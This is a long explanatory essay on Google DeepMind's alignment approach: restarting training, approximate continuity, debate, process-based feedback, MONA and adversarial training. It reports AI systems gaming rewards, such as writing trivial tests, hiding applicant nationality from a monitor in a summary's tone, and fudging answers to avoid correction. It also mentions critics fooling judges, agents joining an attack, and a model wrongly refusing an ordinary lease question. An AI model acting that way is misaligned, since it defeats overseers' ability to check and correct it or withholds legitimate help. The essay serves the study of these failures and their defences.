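A simple calculation shows how much the ability to restart is worth. Suppose that a fraction q of training runs produces a misaligned model, and that a check misses a fraction m of these but never rejects an aligned model. Developers restart until a model passes. The chance that they end up with a misaligned one is

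qm / (qm + 1 − q).

If developers restart training until a model passes a check that misses one bad model in ten, the model that passes has about a 9% chance of being bad when half of all runs go wrong, and about a 47% chance when nine in ten do. Restarting therefore helps much less if training goes wrong by default, as it does on Krakovna and Shah's map. Developers can improve on this by finding out why a run failed and changing the next one, which lowers q, the share of runs that go wrong. This is what the team meant by steering, and it requires more than a pass-or-fail check.

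### Why the plan needs gradual progress

Shah told Wiblin and Harris that people who learn about AI safety from internet forums often use worst-case reasoning to estimate what will happen. They imagine how a misaligned superintelligence would defeat a technique and conclude that the technique won't work. Shah thought this reasoning was fair if such a system already exists, because it could find any trick a person can think of. But developers can apply most techniques from the start of training, when the network has random weights and isn't working against anyone.

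The reply works only if there is a useful intermediate stage between random weights and a superintelligence. In March, Krakovna and Shah wrote of scaled-up foundation models and probably a few more fundamental innovations, which suggests such a stage, but they didn't say how smooth it would be. Shah was explicit in his interview, where he gave his own view that capabilities would improve more or less continuously, with no distinct point at which everything changes, though he expected progress to feel "crazy fast" by normal human standards.

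He also expected that, along the way, there would be AI systems much better than people at many things, which could help with alignment research and with supervising the next generation of systems. In 2023 he thought models weren't quite good enough for this, and the team mostly counted on other people to build the tools.

Shah's best guess was that researchers who think this kind of work is hopeless believe in a core of general intelligence, which AI systems will at some point acquire in a sharp phase transition. On this view, a model is at first a collection of mediocre mechanisms that can do some useful things, and after the transition it really pursues goals and never passes up free resources. Better oversight and interpretability would make the system look aligned before the transition, when they don't matter, and would stop working after it. Shah wasn't sure that he had found the crux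 of the disagreement, and suspected that these researchers would say he hadn't.

Shah distinguished a phase transition from a fast takeoff, which is commonly defined as the world economy doubling in one year without first having doubled over four years. He could imagine a fast takeoff without a phase transition. For example, models around GPT-6 or GPT-7 might become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement while still working much as before. But a phase transition could ruin the plan even if the economy grew slowly, because the methods would have been tested on systems that worked differently.

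Shah mentioned one piece of evidence against the core of general intelligence, though he thought it should hardly change anyone's mind: people are generally intelligent, yet most of them don't spend their lives gathering power. He recalled a story about medical students who wouldn't guess on an important multiple-choice exam even after a classmate showed them that guessing would raise their expected score. He was less confident that this would hold for a system able to invent every technology by itself. But he thought the intermediate systems would by then have changed the situation so much that nobody could forecast it well.

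### Who needs to win only once

Another reader accepted that developers have advantages but pointed out that a misaligned model needs to win only once. A defender of the plan answered that this shifts the odds only slightly, because people also need to win only once, by building one aligned "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own authority and ends the period of acute risk.

The defender didn't expect anyone to build a sovereign, or a single misaligned AI to take over, while humans were still doing a meaningful part of alignment research. The defender thought it more likely that there would be many AI systems that could overpower humanity together but not individually. The reader summarised the argument as two cases, and the defender agreed. If one AI could take over alone, one aligned AI would probably be enough to end the danger. If no AI could do either alone, a single misaligned system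 wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe.

This symmetry is weaker than it looks. If one system can decide the outcome, it matters which kind comes first, and an aligned system that obeys laws and asks for permission may be slower than a misaligned one. If it takes many systems, having many protects people only if they don't all fail together. Companies run thousands of copies of the same model, and if training gave the model a wrong goal, every copy has it. Agents can also draw each other into an attack, as in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which many OpenAI agents took part. The defender showed that one misaligned model need not be fatal, but developers can't count on many independent chances.

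### Practising on the strongest models

Shah expected alignment to involve a lot of practical knowledge that nobody would learn from a paper, rather than a solution that came with a proof. Examples include how to word the instructions for human raters, which prompt gets a model to write useful critiques, and whether red-teaming deserves five times as much effort as interpretability. People pick up this knowledge by working on real systems. He thought most of his own impact would come from having it and advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind, when it built a dangerous system.

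He was keen on Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent, for the same reason. Trying to make the strongest available model do what people want today lets researchers test techniques they hope to use later. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2023 plan, adding that some methods, including debate, can only work on large models.

Researchers can reverse an earlier plan as they learn more. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah recalled that two or three years earlier people had liked the idea of adding alignment papers and forum posts to the pretraining data to make models better at alignment research. Opinion had since shifted towards filtering such material out, because it might teach a model to play a malicious AI or give a misaligned model details of the safeguards it had to evade. Shah didn't cite experiments for these arguments, so the example shows that best practice changes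 quickly, but not that experience with real models caused this change.

The need for strong models was also Shah's best argument against the open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A stronger model writes better critiques of other models' answers, and researchers can more easily make it misaligned on purpose in a simulated world to study as an example. Shah therefore cared about what he called "capabilities-adjusted safety time", meaning the time safety researchers have, weighted by the capability of the models they can work with.

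A pause could reduce the time researchers have to study advanced models before the first truly dangerous system arrives. Suppose that system's arrival date depends on chips, algorithms and budgets, and that all three keep growing during a six-month pause. The dangerous system then arrives on the same date as before, but the model after GPT-4 arrives six months later, so researchers have six months less to study it. If the pause also delays the dangerous system by six months, researchers have as much time with the new model as they would have had without a pause, and six more months with the models they already have.

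Shah called the harmful case plausible and gave it a 20% or 30% chance. Overall, he thought the whole world should slow down if somebody could enforce it, but he was less sure that any single company should. He also discussed an argument, which Wiblin attributed to OpenAI's Sam Altman, that a pause creates an overhang, in which computing power and ideas accumulate and then produce a sudden jump. Shah thought a six-month pause would create only a small overhang and was worth it, but he found the argument compelling for a 20-year pause. A long pause in training could therefore cause the kind of jump that the team's plan needs to avoid.

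He thought computing power was a reasonable way to define the limit for six months. Over several years, the permitted amount might have to shrink, since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

### Irving's doubt about the step past human level

Geoffrey Irving led most of the work on alignment components in 2023. He later became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute and then cofounded Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he expected a phase shift when models go from human level to superintelligence, and that all existing data comes from before that shift.

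This differs from the phase transition Shah described because it doesn't require a jump in capabilities. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good while the model is below their level. Once the model is above their level, models increasingly supply the feedback that developers use to train them. Capabilities could rise smoothly and still cross the point where human judgement stops being reliable. Gradual progress therefore doesn't resolve Irving's objection, although it may give researchers more time to prepare.

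The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that superhuman programs for the board game Go hadn't caused a catastrophe. Irving replied that Go does show the problem. If developers train a program against an opponent of fixed strength, it soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a good amateur, noticed that he too got worse after too many games against weak players. In the analogy, human raters are the weak opponent, and a model that trains against their judgement long enough gets better at winning approval and worse at the task.

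A Go program can avoid this by playing against itself, since its opponent improves along with it and the rules always determine who won. The same is true of mathematics when a computer can check the proof. Researchers can therefore learn little about Irving's worry from superhuman results in such fields. They would learn more from work where models are better than their judges and nobody can easily check the answer.

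Irving's other example was Sparrow, which the team had trained mainly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at not saying racist things, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it wrote extremely racist poems while still avoiding racism in factual answers. Reed suggested that a much more capable model wouldn't make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may well improve with capability, but said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had just refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

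These stories show that good behaviour in one area doesn't guarantee it in another. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because anyone could see that the poems were racist. Irving said that the usual remedy is to change the data or the algorithm, which is the kind of learning from current systems that Shah recommended. The dangerous failures are the ones developers can't see. In a summary of the interview, Reed noted that when a capabilities experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but they may not be able to undo a sufficiently serious alignment failure.

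Irving also rejected Shah's argument that training on tasks of a week or a month is unlikely to produce a system that tries to take over the world. He said Shah was confusing the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model might spend a week writing a plan that takes several years to carry out, and each part might take less than a week. If the model had learned to correct its own errors, it could carry out the whole plan without having trained on a long task.

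Irving's reply is a good one about what a system could do, but Shah's argument was mainly about which goals training would give it. On that point, Irving just supposed that the system had acquired a goal lasting several years. His reply still matters for the plan, because developers who use task length to judge how dangerous a model is may get less warning than they expect.

Shah conceded in December 2025 that AI systems will at some point go from being unable to take over to being able to, and that safety techniques have to work both before and after that point. A system that knew where the point was could behave well until it got there. He still expected that researchers could foresee many of the underlying difficulties and work on them early, such as how to oversee a system more capable than they are. Wiblin also recorded his view that success with current models isn't strong evidence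 about superhuman ones.

One reader of the transcript noticed some tension between those views. If success with current systems is little evidence about superhuman ones, it isn't obvious why practice on current systems should make anyone optimistic. Shah answers that practice is for finding and solving particular problems, and that his team doesn't need to solve all of them now. It tries to foresee which problems will matter over the next three months to five years. If it isn't ready for them, the options include slowing down, pausing and talking to governments. This is sensible if five years of warning is enough for the hardest problem, but it would fail if that problem needed ten years of theory.

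Irving wanted to start on that theory immediately. Besides experiments on the newest models, he proposed small experiments designed to include an obstacle that will matter later, and mathematical models of superhuman systems. When current models debate each other, they become inaccurate after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments on today's models therefore can't show how a long debate between superhuman systems would go, but researchers can write down what it should look like and try to prove whether it would work.

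He thought that the companies' mixture of character training, oversight and monitoring could succeed, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. He also wanted AI development to slow down immediately, partly because safe training methods may turn out to be two to ten times slower than the alternatives, and a company in a close race won't choose them.

### Testing the assumption

In 2025 the team named this assumption "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner et al., 2025). The assumption is that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the inputs that produce them, mainly computing power and research effort. The team did not assume that progress would be gradual in calendar time, because AI systems that do research could make those inputs grow very quickly.

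In symbols, let x stand for the inputs and C(x) for the capability they produce. The speed of progress over time is

dC/dt = C′(x) × dx/dt.

Under approximate continuity, C(x) has no sudden steps, but inputs can grow at any rate dx/dt. A year of very rapid progress is therefore compatible with the assumption, provided that inputs also grew a great deal.

Testing this requires a measure of capability that lasts longer than a single benchmark, since models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which Shah was a co-author, put models and benchmarks on one scale. They modelled a score as

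score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. With a = 1, a model two points below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 12%, and one two points above it scores about 88%. Because many models take several of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common. A steep rise on one benchmark may then turn out to be a modest step on the common scale.

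An obvious objection to continuity is emergence, where a larger network suddenly has a new ability that nobody knew about until somebody tested for it. In 2023, Shah said this had been perhaps the biggest theme in machine learning over the previous year or two. Some of the suddenness may come from measuring success on whole tasks. Shah noted that long plans require very high reliability at each step. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%.

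If evaluators test only the complete task, an ability will seem to appear abruptly even though the model improved steadily. The ability is no less dangerous for having developed gradually, since a completed attack does the damage. Evaluators should therefore measure the steps as well, and test with a safety margin.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so developers need only a sixth of the computing power to reach the same capability a year later. A limit on computing power meant to hold capabilities steady would have to fall at that rate. With hardware unchanged, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 15 months. If AI systems tripled the pace of research, the same gain would take about five months, leaving safety researchers a third of the time to study the models in between.

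Irving told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, because models had improved rapidly over the previous couple of years and progress could keep accelerating. Reed noted that Irving also thought it could take 10 to 20 years, and hoped it would.

Irving's forecast doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability. Models are better at tasks with results that a computer can check than at fuzzier ones that call for intuition or loose planning. He expects companies to narrow the gap by steadily collecting more data. They can learn from how people use their models which kinds of task are missing from the training data, then buy or generate examples. He thinks the fuzzier skills will lag, but not by years.

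Such uneven progress fits Shah's expectation that AGI would not arrive at a single moment. It also suggests that models will surpass their human supervisors at some kinds of work well before others. If some of that work is hard to check, researchers could study Irving's phase shift on a small scale.

All of this is consistent with approximate continuity, which allows for fast progress when inputs grow fast, but such progress would make the plan harder to carry out. Human researchers need months to study a model, argue about the results and persuade a company to change course. If each generation lasts only a few months, people may not learn enough from one to prepare for the next, even if capabilities increase continuously with computing power and research effort. Alignment research could keep up if AI sped it up by the same factor, but that depends on how much of the research AI can do well.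 Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof.

Refuting approximate continuity would require a large jump in general capability without a comparable increase in inputs. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, this might be a model several years of progress ahead of its predecessor after only a slightly larger training run and an ordinary amount of research. The gain would have to appear across many unrelated tasks rather than on one benchmark, and in the individual steps of long tasks as well as the final scores. A single idea that made training a hundred times more efficient would also count if it took little research to find.

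Capabilities could also rise smoothly without the grey area ever appearing. Developers might discover a deceptive model, check the copies saved during training, and find no sign of deception before the first copy that was already good at hiding it. If that happened repeatedly, with checks that did find deception in models trained to deceive, it would count heavily against the plan, because developers would have had no earlier warning that they needed to change course.

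## Giving models better feedback than unaided human ratings

Developers can redirect training only if somebody notices that an answer deserved a lower rating. In ordinary RLHF, the rater is a person with limited time and often no special knowledge, who may reward an answer that looks right but is wrong, like the lease answer that missed the appendix. A stronger model makes this problem worse because it is better at finding answers that a rater wrongly approves.

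Shah described the easiest remedies to Wiblin and Harris in 2023. Developers can train raters better and give them clearer instructions. They can also have the model criticise its own answer and show the criticism to the rater, who might then learn about the appendix and mark the answer down. A critique takes little more than some computation and a few extra minutes of reading, but its failures are hard to see. If it misses the mistake, or the model has learned not to mention it, the rater may become more confident in a wrong answer.

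Shah also thought people would probably still prefer some wrong answers even after a good explanation. A model that was really trying to help might then fudge its answers in those few cases so that training didn't select against it. He counted that as a success, which is a generous standard, since a model that fudged for a bad reason would earn the same ratings.

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

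DeepMind asked raters narrower questions to train Sparrow, its dialogue agent from September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the researchers divided good conduct into 23 plain-language rules and asked raters about each one separately. One rule in an example that DeepMind (2022) published was "Do not pretend to have a human identity". Training combined a reward for following the rules with a reward for answers that raters preferred overall.

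Shah illustrated the advantage with a rule against giving medical advice. A network that predicts whether an answer is good has to learn everything that could make an answer good or bad. A network that only has to detect medical advice probably has a much easier task. Developers can use this detector during training, or after release to block answers that break the rule.

Sparrow could also search the internet with Google and show raters the passages it relied on. For factual questions, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Neither result was good enough for a product. A passage can support an answer and still be wrong, and someone with an 8% chance of success at each independent attempt has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Irving called Sparrow a proof of concept that wasn't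 ready to deploy, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. DeepMind described the rules as preliminary and wanted outside experts to help improve them.

This method requires people to write rules and collect judgements on each one. It can fail because nobody wrote the rule that was needed, or because the model doesn't apply a rule in a new setting. The racist poems that Irving recalled in 2026 seem to be an example of the second failure. He told Reed that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had disagreed about generalisation on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Irving trusted generalisation less, partly because of his experience of training models.

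### Judging the steps as well as the answer

Sparrow's raters still judged finished answers. Outcome-based feedback is given only on the final result, while process-based feedback is given on each step that leads to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model.

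In one math problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly answered 12, but its reasoning stated that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day. A rater who checks only the final answer would reward this response.

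The researchers therefore counted wrong final answers, and also had people look for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. In each case below, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers; vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
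| Imitation of people's written solutions; vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers; reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation; reward model trained on judgements of steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning; reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning; reward model trained on judgements of steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

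A developer who looked only at final answers would see little difference between the first two models, although the first gave faulty reasoning considerably more often. The reasoning error rates are noisy, because people checked only 200 solutions per model and didn't always agree. The first model's rate is 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The second model's range, 4.8% to 18%, overlaps with the first's.

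The last two rows of the table show that, surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers worked about as well as one trained on judgements of steps. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a network finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that the result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other work a bad step can help. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

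Process-based feedback takes much more human effort than feedback on final answers. A final answer is one to four tokens (short pieces of text that language models process), while a written solution is hundreds. To train the reward model on steps, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. After removing about a fifth of this data, the researchers had labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions. Raters also have to understand the work, so while anyone can compare two chip designs by their power consumption, judging each design decision takes an expert.

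Process-based feedback is attractive for alignment mainly because it gives a model less incentive to tamper with its own evaluation. If training rewards an assistant for its users' total satisfaction, the assistant could learn to push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a rater instead judges each action on its own, an action earns no extra reward for later changes it causes in users' preferences. Even with perfect raters, process-based feedback has a weakness, because the steps a model writes down may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

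### Debate and its obstacle

A sufficiently capable model will write steps that no rater can check alone. Debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the rater help from a second model rewarded for finding mistakes. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. For example, if one model says that a lease allows a cat, the other can refute it by quoting the appendix that forbids cats.

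Irving used Lyndon Johnson to illustrate why an equally able opponent helps. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could decide when to call a vote. He watched senators leave the chamber for a snack or the bathroom, and called the vote when those remaining favoured his side. Irving thought someone as skilled as Johnson on the other side would have told everyone about the trick, and they would have changed the rule.

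In theory, debate could let a judge settle an argument far too long to read. Suppose model A claims a result from a calculation of a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. A must also state what the calculation looked like halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, so model B picks that half and A must do the same for it. After 20 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can decide every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but that may take an astronomical amount of time.

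The team stressed in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that real models aren't perfect debaters. A dishonest model can break an easy question into hard ones that its opponent can't answer. Suppose A defends a false claim with an argument that has 100 hard parts, one of which is flawed. B can recognize that the claim is false but can't tell which part is flawed. If B has to choose one part for the judge to examine, it will pick the flawed one only one time in 100, so A will usually win. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It is serious for training because the judge rewards the dishonest model.

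### What doubly-efficient debate proves

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest model can win with limited computation, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computation. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

In the simplest version, A writes out all its reasoning, B names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each model. These copies can't communicate, so it is hard for a dishonest model to keep its answers consistent. If the reasoning has T steps, the honest models need computation proportional to roughly T log T, while the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T.

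People don't always agree, so a more realistic version treats human judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. B objects to this step. The developers then ask human raters whether they see a clear flaw, and A wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

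This version works well only if small errors don't build up over a long argument. The proof therefore assumes a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement.

In the worst case K is about as large as T, since tiny errors at every step can add up. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million-step argument. Even a number of judgements that doesn't depend on T can be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples of a single disputed judgement. Nobody would run the protocol in that form, but it shows that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument. The verdict is right at least three times in five, and taking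 the majority verdict over repeated debates makes it more reliable.

The theorems also assume that people could check the whole argument if they had enough time, and that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately. Human judgement defines the right answer, so the theorems offer no protection if people are consistently wrong about a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this problem open, along with what to do when a powerful model reaches a correct conclusion by reasoning that has no human-checkable version of manageable length. The obfuscated-arguments problem therefore remains in the cases where developers would need debate most.

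In 2025 the same three researchers published a version of debate in which a "prover" debates an "estimator". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits them with analysing when such debates remain sound despite obfuscated arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with comparable efficiency that need only one model to convince the judge.

### Experiments with weak judges

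In 2024 the team tested debate on existing models without training them to debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Judges did better with debate, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

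Debate did poorly in the harder comparisons. When only the debaters could read a text, judges did significantly worse than judges who could read it themselves, although theory suggested they should do about as well. When debaters and judge had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which they said debate needs to succeed in the long run. They blamed the judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good, and planned to train the judges first and the debaters afterwards.

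By 2026 they had trained debaters while leaving the judge untrained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They had an automatic checker with the right answers, but in the debate runs they used it only to measure the results.

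One model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In a comparison run without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob's critiques, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

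Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the checker's verdicts gave 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that accuracy didn't decline afterwards. On a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

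Debate training was slower, since only half of each batch improved the solutions and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. It was also fragile, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also restricted what an honest critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge. Models learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but letting Alice reply to the critique offset this.

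Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they think led Wells's team to weaken it artificially. It isn't clear that this explains the different results, and the critics' behaviour is a good reason not to rely on a single success.

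People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single consultant produced no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be chance.

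The human result is encouraging but modest, since guessing between the two possible answers to each question would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also reported that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and their votes were weighted. But when groups of similar people discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

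Kenton and colleagues measured what happens over a long training run, whereas Carro and colleagues measured whether one debate improves one decision. So debate could add little to a single verdict and still keep a model from learning to exploit the judge. Nobody has yet shown that debate does this with human judges, or on the open-ended work it is meant for. On such work, a critic that had learned to fool the judge could go unnoticed because its winning arguments would still look good.

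### MONA: rewarding a step before its results arrive

Debate helps the overseer recognise bad behaviour. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to stop training from teaching some bad behaviour that the overseer can't recognise. They targeted reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a high reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step t to increase the sum of present and future rewards,

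r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the same action to increase only

r(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

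Suppose a model writes tests for a computer program, then writes the program, and is scored on the share of tests the program passes. The model can get a perfect score by writing easy tests that miss faults more rigorous tests would expose.

| Tests | Overseer's rating of the tests | Final score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final score favours easy tests (1.0) over honest ones (0.6). MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's rating, which favours honest tests (0.8) over easy ones (0.3). It uses the final score only to train the later step, in which the model writes the program.

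Adding the rating to the final score in ordinary training would favour honest tests in this example, but only narrowly, by 1.4 to 1.3. If honest tests led to a final score of 0.4, easy tests would score higher, by 1.3 to 1.2. MONA would favour honest tests in both cases, because the final score has no effect on how it trains the first step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this case with Gemini 1.5 Flash, giving both methods the same rewards. The overseer checked whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem, so it couldn't recognise tests that were too easy. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The model's measured score was high, but its programs did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. MONA produced a lower measured score and better programs. The researchers had to prompt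 the model to be a "bad programmer" at the start to leave it room to improve, so the experiment shows that MONA can work but not how often the problem arises.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with more doubt, then used the difference to decide. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

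The overseer's forecast must not depend on actual results. When the researchers replaced it with the decision of a separate, fixed model that read the summary, the hidden signals returned, because that model also responded to the tone. Developers could easily make this mistake, since checking what happens next seems like a way to improve a forecast.

MONA gives up some performance. In 2016, AlphaGo won a game of Go after playing a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. A model trained with MONA probably wouldn't learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which were weak enough for developers to catch and correct most reward hacks. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

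MONA also does not help against a trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Developers have to make the steps short enough to evaluate, and nobody knows how short that is for a very capable system. MONA cuts the training horizon to a single step, far below the week or month that Shah expected for ordinary reinforcement learning. This removes the reward for longer plans, but a model that acquired a long-range goal in some other way could still pursue that goal.

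### Searching for situations where the model fails

Perfect ratings would not rule out goal misgeneralization in new situations. In 2024, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* therefore listed adversarial training, uncertainty estimation and monitoring among the further work needed.

When Uesato and colleagues tested their maths models on pre-algebra problems from a different collection, every model got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, and no type of feedback had a noticeable advantage. The models failed because they lacked skill, not because they had the wrong goals, but the result shows that better feedback on familiar problems may not help with unfamiliar ones.

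In adversarial training, red-teamers find situations in which a model fails, and developers add them to the training data with correct ratings. A red-teamer who asked Sparrow for a racist poem would have found that failure immediately, and the developers could then have trained it on more poems. It would have been much harder to think of testing how Alice's social assistant would behave in a pandemic.

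Finding no failures in testing is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model fails in a fraction p of situations, the chance that n random tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)^n. If it fails in one of every 10,000 situations, 10,000 random tests will all miss the failure 37% of the time, yet a service with a million conversations a day would see about 100 failures daily. A targeted search does much better than random testing, but only for failures that a person or another model searches for.

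Uncertainty estimation could cover some of the remaining cases by having a model abstain when it is unsure. When Uesato and colleagues let one of their models skip the 30% of problems where its reward model was least confident, wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. However, these were familiar kinds of problem, and in a new situation the confidence estimate may be wrong too.

Adversarial training can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Farquhar and colleagues compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. If red-teamers find only a model's clumsy deceptions, training on those examples may teach the model to be honest, or to deceive only where red-teamers don't look. Both results would look the same in the next round of red-teaming, so developers would need evidence other than the model's answers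 to tell them apart.

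## Looking for misaligned reasoning inside models

Developers can look for evidence of misaligned reasoning in the network itself. They can record every number a model computes while it answers a question, so a model that deceives only in situations that red-teamers don't test may still leave a trace in its calculations. But the numbers are hard to interpret. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Shah compared a network to a program with billions of lines of simple arithmetic, such as multiplying an input by 2.43, adding the result to another input, and multiplying by 1.26. Someone could run the program by hand and still not know why the model gave its answer.

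Mechanistic interpretability sets a high standard for explaining how a network works. Researchers have to say which algorithm they think the network runs and then show which weights carry out each part of it. Shah was also keen on less strict kinds of interpretability.

### What partial understanding could do

Wiblin raised the common objection that interpretability would always lag behind the models that mattered because models were improving so quickly. Shah largely accepted this as an argument against the most ambitious goal, a full explanation of a network's algorithm, which he didn't expect anyone to achieve. Without a full explanation, nobody can check whether there are any circumstances in which a model would deceive people.

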